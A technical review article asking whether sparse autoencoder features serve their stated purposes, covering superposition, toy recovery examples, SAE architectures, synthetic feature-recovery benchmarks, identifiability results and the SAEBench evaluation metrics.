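# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Serve Their Stated Purposes?

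## What were sparse autoencoders supposed to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a legal citation. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the technique to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and reports that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

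Whether SAEs work depends on what they are meant to do. In April 2024 Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, published a research agenda centred on SAEs. In the discussion that followed, he named three purposes for them: to be the main building block of a mathematical description of a network, to be the main building block of a "decompiled" network, and to take features out of superposition. Superposition is the problem SAEs were introduced to solve.

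### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and the model would be easiest to interpret if each neuron tracked one property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions neurons in vision models that respond to curves or to dog heads, but adds that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so you learn very little about the input from knowing that it fired.

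The alternative is to look for directions. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is approximately

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. A neuron is then just the special case of a direction that lies along one axis. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider three and lean, without much attachment, towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron of its own.

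A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than that by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what to generalise from toy networks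 to real ones.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and the recovery methods, gives the example of two perpendicular features, one per neuron, that are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a second example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even when the features don't overlap. Bricken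 and colleagues had tried to train language models without superposition but still found polysemantic neurons in them, so they turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting example has three features and two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues identify the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement when the features are equally important and equally sparse, and Shi and colleagues work through what one can read back from it. Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

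$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The inner product of any two of them is $-0.5$. We read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The activation is then $w_1$, and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the interference and recovers the three feature strengths, 1, 0 and 0, exactly from the activation's two numbers.

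Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The activation is $w_1 + w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right two features are recovered, but at half their true strength. If all three features are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active, so no method can distinguish the two cases using the activation alone.

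Sparsity keeps the damage small. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

Better readout weights can't fix the half-strength error here. For the first readout to give 1 when feature 1 is alone, and still 1 when feature 2 or feature 3 joins it, its weight vector would have to be perpendicular to both $w_2$ and $w_3$. In a plane, only the zero vector is, and a readout with zero weights gives the same output on every input. The strengths can still be recovered from the activation, since a search for the smallest set of non-negative strengths that rebuilds $w_1 + w_2$ returns exactly 1, 1, 0. A linear map followed by a ReLU is less powerful than such a search. Shi and colleagues report a general version of this gap. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a number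 of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can work with a number that grows in proportion to it, up to a logarithmic factor.

### The autoencoder

In the triangle the three directions are given. In a trained language model nobody knows the directions, the strengths, or how many features there are. An SAE has to learn all of it from activations alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

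$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ entries and $z$ has $n$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions that the SAE has learned, one per latent, and together they form its dictionary. We reserve the word "feature" for something the network has, because the question is whether the SAE's latents coincide with the network's features.

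Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the summed strengths of the active latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the solution would not be unique, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways. The dictionary's directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to match, without making $z$ sparser.

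Bricken and colleagues chose this simple design over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms because it scales to very large datasets. They trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer. The half-strength error in the triangle example is a drawback of this simple design.

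The penalty has a cost of its own. Say that a single feature is active at strength 1 and the SAE has found its direction perfectly. The loss is then $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the feature even in the easiest possible case. Much of the later work on SAE design tries to get sparsity without this shrinkage, or to steer which latents the SAE learns:

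- The ReLU SAE is the version above, with its penalty on the total strength of the latents.
- The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token.
- In the BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, the limit applies to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another while the average stays fixed.
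- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which the first block of latents must rebuild the activation by itself before later and more specialised latents may help.

Nearly every SAE experiment uses L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. Allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier, so there is a trade-off between low L0 and high explained variance.

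To test whether the reconstruction keeps what the network needs, which neither number measures, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the network runs and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. It preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, measured against the damage from setting the activations to zero. But GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the second measure, because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

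### The 2024 agenda

Sharkey's agenda makes SAEs part of a larger plan for explaining whole networks in three steps. Researchers first break the network into parts, such as neurons, directions, or pieces of the weights, without yet interpreting them (mathematical description). They then describe what each part does (semantic description). Finally, they test predictions based on those descriptions (validation). For example, if a latent tracks the grammatical gender of nouns, then ablating it (setting it to zero) should leave the network unable to choose the right article. When such predictions fail, researchers look for different parts or better descriptions.

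Sharkey judged ways of dividing a network into parts by how well they trade off accuracy against length of description. A network's own weights describe it with perfect accuracy, but reading out billions of numbers explains nothing. A good mathematical description captures as much as possible of what the network does with as few parts as possible, and a good semantic description predicts well with few words per part. Sharkey held that earlier candidates each fell short on at least one of these criteria. Neurons need long labels because they are polysemantic. Polytopes, the regions of activation space within which a network behaves as a linear function, follow the network's behaviour closely, but there are far too many of them.

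SAEs seemed to suit this trade-off because their loss has a term for each side of it. The reconstruction term rewards accuracy, and the sparsity term rewards using few latents at a time. The latents also seemed easier to label than neurons. Sharkey acknowledged that the link between sparsity and short labels had no formal justification, and was based only on the observation that it appeared to work and a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features.

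The match is imperfect in two ways. First, an SAE rebuilds activations, which can vary a lot along a direction without affecting anything the network later does. Sharkey raised this problem himself, and the agenda reports early work on SAEs trained to preserve the activity of later layers and the network's output. Second, the penalty limits the number of latents active on one token, not the number in the dictionary. For this reason, a commenter on the agenda doubted that SAEs shorten a description at all.

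The agenda's second objective was to decompile networks. The term comes from software, where a decompiler turns machine code back into something like source code. Sharkey proposed to train SAEs at every layer and connect them with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input rather than reconstruct the input. Each transcoder would predict one layer's latents from those of the layer before. The result would be a version of the network that runs from start to end on sparse features and never converts back to neurons. Anyone could then inspect the transcoders' weights to see which features drive which. Sharkey hoped that developers would release a decompiled version alongside every large model for auditors to examine. He thought the research community might manage this within about a year and a half, if someone first found a satisfactory way to decompose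 attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens.

### The objection, and three purposes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the agenda seemed to rest on the assumption that SAEs work well at their stated purpose. He thought the evidence for this was unclear and said he would bet against it. He was also unsure that "superposition" and "polysemanticity" were good concepts for what happens inside networks, though he thought they were probably at least partly right. He considered SAEs a reasonable direction to explore and a likely improvement on earlier methods in some cases. He was criticizing their absolute performance, and he thought researchers in the field believed they had made more progress than their results supported.

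Sharkey replied that SAEs had three purposes, and supposed that Greenblatt had meant mathematical description and maybe decompilation. He was not fully convinced that SAEs were the final solution to either, but he defended working with them because he considered them the best method then available for ambitious interpretability, and because imperfect methods often teach researchers something. He expressed no such doubt about the third purpose, taking features out of superposition.

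The distinction is useful well beyond that exchange, because the purposes ask for different things.

| Purpose | What the SAE has to supply | It can fall short even when |
|---|---|---|
| Take features out of superposition | One latent per feature, pointing in the feature's direction and active when the feature is present | the reconstruction is perfect |
| Describe the network mathematically | Few parts that together reproduce closely what the network does | every latent matches a real feature |
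| Decompile the network | Parts for each layer, and rules by which they produce the parts of the next layer | each layer's dictionary is correct and compact |

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still miss the features, as the triangle shows. Suppose we add $w_1 + w_2$, $w_1 + w_3$ and $w_2 + w_3$ to the three original directions. These sums also have length 1, and the six directions are spaced 60 degrees apart around the circle. Each latent has the encoder $\text{ReLU}(2r - 1)$, where $r$ is the readout along its direction. If features are either absent or present at strength 1, this SAE reconstructs every possible activation exactly with at most one active latent. When two features are active, the SAE with the three true directions uses two latents and returns only half the activation. L0 and explained variance therefore both favor the six-latent dictionary, even though it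 splits feature 1 across three latents, one for feature 1 alone, one for features 1 and 2 together, and one for features 1 and 3 together.

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space with directions, but would have no interesting structure. Real SAEs are finite, but the incentive is the same. Shi and colleagues explain that representing a combination of properties with one latent uses fewer active latents than representing each property separately, so the sparsity term itself favours some of these mergers. But merging features also requires a larger dictionary, which partly offsets this reduction. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, and a dictionary with an entry for each pair is much longer to write down, however few entries are active at once.

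The same example also shows the reverse case, in which an SAE separates features well but describes the activations inaccurately. The three-latent SAE has exactly the right directions, but it loses half of the activation on every input with two active features. In a real network, the features could also all be genuine but so numerous that a complete list of them would be no shorter than the weights.

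Decompilation also requires an account of the network's computation. Suppose the next layer of the toy network has a neuron that reads along $w_1$ and applies a ReLU. Its connections to the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative connections exist only because three directions had to share a plane, and when feature 2 or 3 is active alone, the ReLU outputs zero. Someone reading the weights could still conclude that features 2 and 3 inhibit the neuron, so a correct dictionary can give a misleading account of the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining the whole network.

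A working substitute also doesn't prove that its parts are the right ones. The original network already computes each layer from the last without error, using neurons that nobody can read. A sparse substitute could match its outputs through a different computation. Shi and colleagues therefore treat three claims as separate, each needing its own evidence: that a method has identified the feature directions, that its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and that its account predicts the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to.

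The purposes also differ in how they can be tested. A description can be short and accurate whether or not the network really consists of features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or features are only a convenient way to talk about them, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models suggested that models are made of them. Taking features out of superposition, however, presupposes that there are particular features with particular directions, which an SAE either finds or doesn't. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so the direct test needs data or a network in which the experimenter put the features there.

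## Do they recover features when the true ones are known?

In the simplest direct test, an experimenter writes down a list of features, called ground-truth features, generates activations from them, trains an SAE on those activations alone, and compares the SAE's dictionary with the list. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a latent looks meaningful.

### Scoring recovery

The simplest score takes each true feature and looks for the latent with the closest direction. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a feature direction $d_i$ and latent directions $w_j$,

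$$\text{recovery}(d_i) = \max_j \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

Researchers then either count the features that score above a threshold such as 0.8 or average the score over all features. A threshold of 0.8 is fairly lenient, since it allows angles of up to 37 degrees.

The average can be higher for a worse dictionary when there are fewer latents than features. For example, an SAE might have 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features in 768 dimensions. If every latent matches one feature exactly, the other 12,288 features resemble a latent only by chance, and the average is about 0.35. If each latent instead mixes its own four features equally, every feature has a similarity of 0.5 to its latent, so the average is 0.5. One-to-one matching avoids this problem by pairing each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as large as possible, then averaging over the pairs. The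 exact dictionary then scores 1 and the mixed one 0.5.

Neither score depends on when the latents fire. The six-latent dictionary for the triangle contains all three true directions, so it scores perfectly on both, yet its latent for feature 1 never fires when another feature is active. A third score therefore treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. If another feature is active on half of feature 1's appearances, the latent for feature 1 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the field's metrics, Chanin (2026) describes one-to-one matching as a test of the dictionary and F1 as a test of the encoder.

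### Random features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each activation by adding about 20 of these directions, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions. This one had 32 times as many, which is closer to the dictionaries researchers train on language models. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the approximate number active at once.

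When all features were equally likely to be active, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Even so, these three SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67.

A wrong dictionary can do this well because it has 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. Even if the directions are random, the best of them will typically have a similarity of about 0.35 to any given activation. That latent alone accounts for about an eighth of the activation's squared length, and the SAE can use twenty latents for each activation.

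TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to determine the directions, so the other three SAEs failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on the number of active features per activation makes training less likely to settle on an alternative dictionary. They may be right, but the result is surprising because the number of active features varies between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to that variation.

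In a second version of the experiment, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%. They recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, although Matryoshka found somewhat more of the moderately common ones and missed some of the most common.

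The reconstruction loss explains this bias. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and strength $c_i$, leaving it out adds roughly $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$ to the average squared error. The strengths follow the same distribution for every feature, so leaving out the most common feature adds about 20,000 times as much error as leaving out the rarest. In this experiment, the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all firings and the most common 8% for about 55%, so an SAE can miss nine in ten features and still have latents for more than half of the firings.

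Korznikov and colleagues don't think TopK's advantage on synthetic data carries over to language models, and they call it an artifact of the simplified setup. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained SAEs of TopK and other architectures scored little better than versions with parts frozen at random values. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can measure recovery on Gemma.

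### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

Features in language depend on one another. A text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and legal terms tend to appear together. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with this kind of structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Firing rates fall gradually from 40% for the most frequent feature to 0.05% for the least frequent. The test arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Within a tree, a child feature can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent can be active, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. The features also have weak random correlations.

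The SAEs in this benchmark have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model always has more features than the SAE has latents. They trained five architectures on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds. Matryoshka SAEs had the best one-to-one matching and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on every measure. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision for every architecture.

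For comparison, they trained linear probes (linear classifiers that learn from labelled examples) to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout could detect nearly all of these features almost perfectly. This is a demanding comparison because the SAE had no labels. The 0.88 score measures the quality of the SAE's latents and ignores the three quarters of features that have no latent of their own.

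Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied how much the features overlapped by changing the number of dimensions. As the overlap increased, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but their matching and F1 scores fell, while the other architectures reconstructed worse. A more flexible encoder can apparently exploit accidental overlaps between features to lower its error without learning the features. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry when they chose a simple encoder over stronger algorithms.

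Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. The table shows their results in all three settings. The last two columns give the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

| Architecture | Equal firing rates: features recovered | Long-tailed rates: features recovered | SynthSAEBench, L0 of 20 | SynthSAEBench, L0 of 100 |
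|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here and first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, which don't include the plain TopK SAE. The two sets of runs can't have used the same width and scoring. With 4,096 latents, no dictionary could average much more than 0.5 over all 16,384 features, so TopK's 0.825 must come from a wider dictionary or a score averaged over fewer features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified Matryoshka training to reduce the number of latents that never fire. Until someone varies these choices separately, it would be unwise to conclude from either ranking that one architecture recovers features better.

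The two results also differ on whether explained variance tracks recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' SynthSAEBench runs, the architectures with higher explained variance mostly had better recovery too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one architecture had the best reconstruction and a different one had the best recovery. Explained variance may track recovery in some comparisons, but not reliably.

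### Why latents mix features

One well-understood cause of poor recovery is feature hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents and the features are correlated (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and one latent. Suppose that 30% of activations consist of feature 1 alone, 10% consist of features 1 and 2 together, and the rest are zero. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the reconstruction misses feature 2 on 10% of activations, and the average squared error is 0.1. If the latent turns towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$, the error becomes

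$$0.5 - \left[\,0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2\,\right]$$

The error is smallest at about 17 degrees, where it equals 0.07. The SAE lowers its error by almost a third by learning a direction that matches neither feature. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a pure one would.

Other kinds of dependence lead to different mixtures. If the two features tend to avoid each other, the latent gains a negative component of feature 2. If they are positively correlated but each can occur alone, a strong enough penalty can keep feature 2 out of the latent. If they are independent, the latent learns feature 1 correctly, but the SAE's constant offset absorbs some of feature 2. When the SAE has a latent for each feature, ordinary correlation does no harm in these examples, but a strict hierarchy still causes feature absorption,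 in which a general latent fails to fire when a more specific one has taken over its direction.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing the training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, the old latents' directions should shift along the new directions by more than expected by chance. This happened in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents. The effect was considerably smaller in wider SAEs but never reached zero. Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow by design.

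The wrong L0 has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reports a toy model with an average of 11 active features. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, because merging correlated features let the SAE reconstruct more with its few active latents. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but these results suggest that it is safer to set it too high than too low. The higher scores in the table at an L0 of 100, where the true average is 34, fit with that.

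Hedging and a wrong L0 don't account for all of the failures, though. Three of the four architectures still failed in the experiment with 3,200 random features, even though the features were independent and the width and L0 were correct.

### Networks with known parts

Synthetic activations come from a formula rather than a trained network. Board games offered an early way to test SAEs on trained networks with known features, because the moves so far determine the position on the board. Researchers can train a network on game transcripts, then check whether an SAE trained on its activations has a latent for, say, a knight on a particular square. Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello models this way in 2024 to measure progress in dictionary learning. The same year, Robert Huben reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a model trained on Othello games.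 But researchers chose these features, and if the network represents the board differently, an SAE could find the network's features and still fail the test.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose parts are known by construction. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer contains an MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately. In the version they studied, each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the 8 most active for each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors with positive weights. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given only a written description of a neuron, another language model could tell with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well.

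An SAE was trained to reconstruct the output of the middle layer's MLP, and a transcoder was trained to predict the same output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 latents and used 8 at a time. On average, each true vector had a similarity of 0.709 to its nearest transcoder latent and 0.465 to its nearest SAE latent. Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was small, at 0.038, but the transcoder's was smaller, at 0.010.

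The result is surprising because the SAE's assumptions hold exactly here. Its width and sparsity are correct, and it could have learned the true vectors as its dictionary. Changing the number of active latents or switching to BatchTopK or Matryoshka left its score between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder always scored at least 1.5 times as high.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina attribute the difference to what each module has to learn. An SAE can use any directions whose sparse sums come close to the output. A transcoder must also predict from the input which directions to add, so directions that don't correspond to anything the MLP does help it less. The comparison somewhat favors the transcoder, because it has nearly the same form as the MLP it imitates, even when its rule for choosing latents differs. But the SAE's score is low regardless of the comparison.

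### When recovery is possible in theory

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data determine the features uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Several recent ones apply to SAEs or to sparse coding more generally.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, in the limit of extreme sparsity, the true directions are the unique best solution for an SAE with enough latents. In that limit, almost every input with an active feature has only one, which avoids the shrinkage that occurs when several are active. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, which is true of the triangle. But a $d$-dimensional space has room for at most $2d$ such directions, so in 100 dimensions the theorem covers at most 200 features, far fewer than the 3,200 in the synthetic experiment.

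For less extreme sparsity, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a condition on the spark, the smallest number of feature directions that are linearly dependent. The condition usually requires the spark to be more than twice the number of active features, which ensures that two different sparse combinations can't produce the same activation. The triangle's three directions add up to zero, so its spark is 3 and the condition allows only one active feature. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so 20 active features are well within the limit. *Complete or Sparse* also shows that identifiability generally fails when the representation has too little capacity for the features.

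A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, without requiring the number of features to be known. Its conditions include a cap on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies when two trained SAEs with small reconstruction errors must have nearly the same dictionary, though both could have the same wrong features.

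None of this guarantees that training will find the features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is computationally intractable in general. In their equal-rates experiment, TopK recovered the features, so they were recoverable, but three other SAEs trained on the same kind of data did not recover them.

### The assumption behind the synthetic data

Synthetic activations are sparse sums of fixed directions because the experimenter made them that way, so an SAE's success on them does not show that language models represent anything in this form. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an architecture that fails on their synthetic benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model, because the benchmark is the best case for SAEs, where the hypothesis behind them holds exactly.

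This reply is strong but not conclusive, because synthetic data can also be harder than real data. Random directions overlap regardless of which features occur together, whereas a trained network might arrange its features to limit interference. The amount of overlap matters too. In SynthSAEBench, a feature has an average similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same similarity in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The formula behind that estimate gives about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setup would only be harder, since theirs leaves out correlations, but less overlap would make it easier.

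In support of their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it reproduces several patterns from SAEs trained on language models, including the advantage of supervised probes and the good detection but poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. They conclude that the bottleneck is the architectures and their training, not the hypothesis about how networks represent features. Their results show that the architectures and training fall short, but the hypothesis could also be at fault in real models, and an experiment that assumes it can't rule that out. The Sparse Transformer avoids part of this problem because its directions come from training on text, but its designers imposed the sparse form, a constraint that ordinary language models don't have.

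## Can the standard benchmarks tell a good dictionary from a bad one?

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they judge its SAEs by proxies, scores that should rise as the dictionary improves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight proxies in *SAEBench*, which has become the standard test suite. They trained and scored more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The usual trade-off between L0 and reconstruction was a poor guide to the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics. Whether that makes them better dictionaries depends on what the metrics compute and whether the scores track quality at all.

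### What the eight metrics compute

Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero, the score is

$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Gao and colleagues distrusted this measure because it makes poor reconstructions look better than they are. It also means little without L0. For example, Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses each activation along perpendicular axes. PCA reconstructs perfectly, but with nearly every component active on every token.

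Automated interpretation tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description. In a second call, the model receives 14 new passages and predicts from the description which of them activate the latent. Two of the 14 contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from across its activation range, and ten are random. The score is the model's prediction accuracy over 1,000 latents. A model that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14 passages, so the effective baseline is about 0.71.

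Sparse probing tests whether a known concept, such as French text or a profession, has its own latent. For each of 35 classification tasks, the benchmark picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a linear probe on them, and measures the probe's accuracy on new text. The main results use $k = 1$. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores barely differed between architectures, though every SAE beat probes trained on single raw entries of the activation, which reached an accuracy of 0.65.

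The absorption metric uses spelling properties, such as "starts with S". It takes a linear probe's direction for the property and measures how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction along that direction. If the main "starts with S" latents contribute 3 units and other latents contribute 1, the absorption is 0.25. Whenever the main latents fall short, the default settings count every other latent with a positive contribution as an absorber, however small its overlap with the probe. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be ordinary interference between unrelated directions.

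The other four metrics change latents and measure the effects. RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from an earlier benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether changing latents can edit one fact about an entity and leave the rest alone. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and the benchmark copies some latent values from Tokyo to Paris and puts the decoded result back into the network. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The benchmark learns which latents to copy from 7,000 examples. The disentanglement score averages how often the target fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation). An edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause and about 1 on isolation, for a disentanglement score of about 0.5.

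Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased probe. In its training data every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe can use gender to predict profession. The benchmark then sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is the share of the gap to an unbiased probe that this closes:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

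If ablation raises the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.75 and an unbiased probe reaches 0.95, SCR is one third.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe per class, such as one for each of five professions. It zeroes the $N$ latents most relevant to one class and measures how much each probe's accuracy drops. The score for that class is the drop in its own probe minus the average drop in the others. If the accountant probe loses 0.30 and the others lose 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing for SCR and TPP because it is a stricter test than steering. Steering a few latents hard can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, but zeroing removes a concept only if the chosen latents hold all of it. Their main results use $N = 20$.

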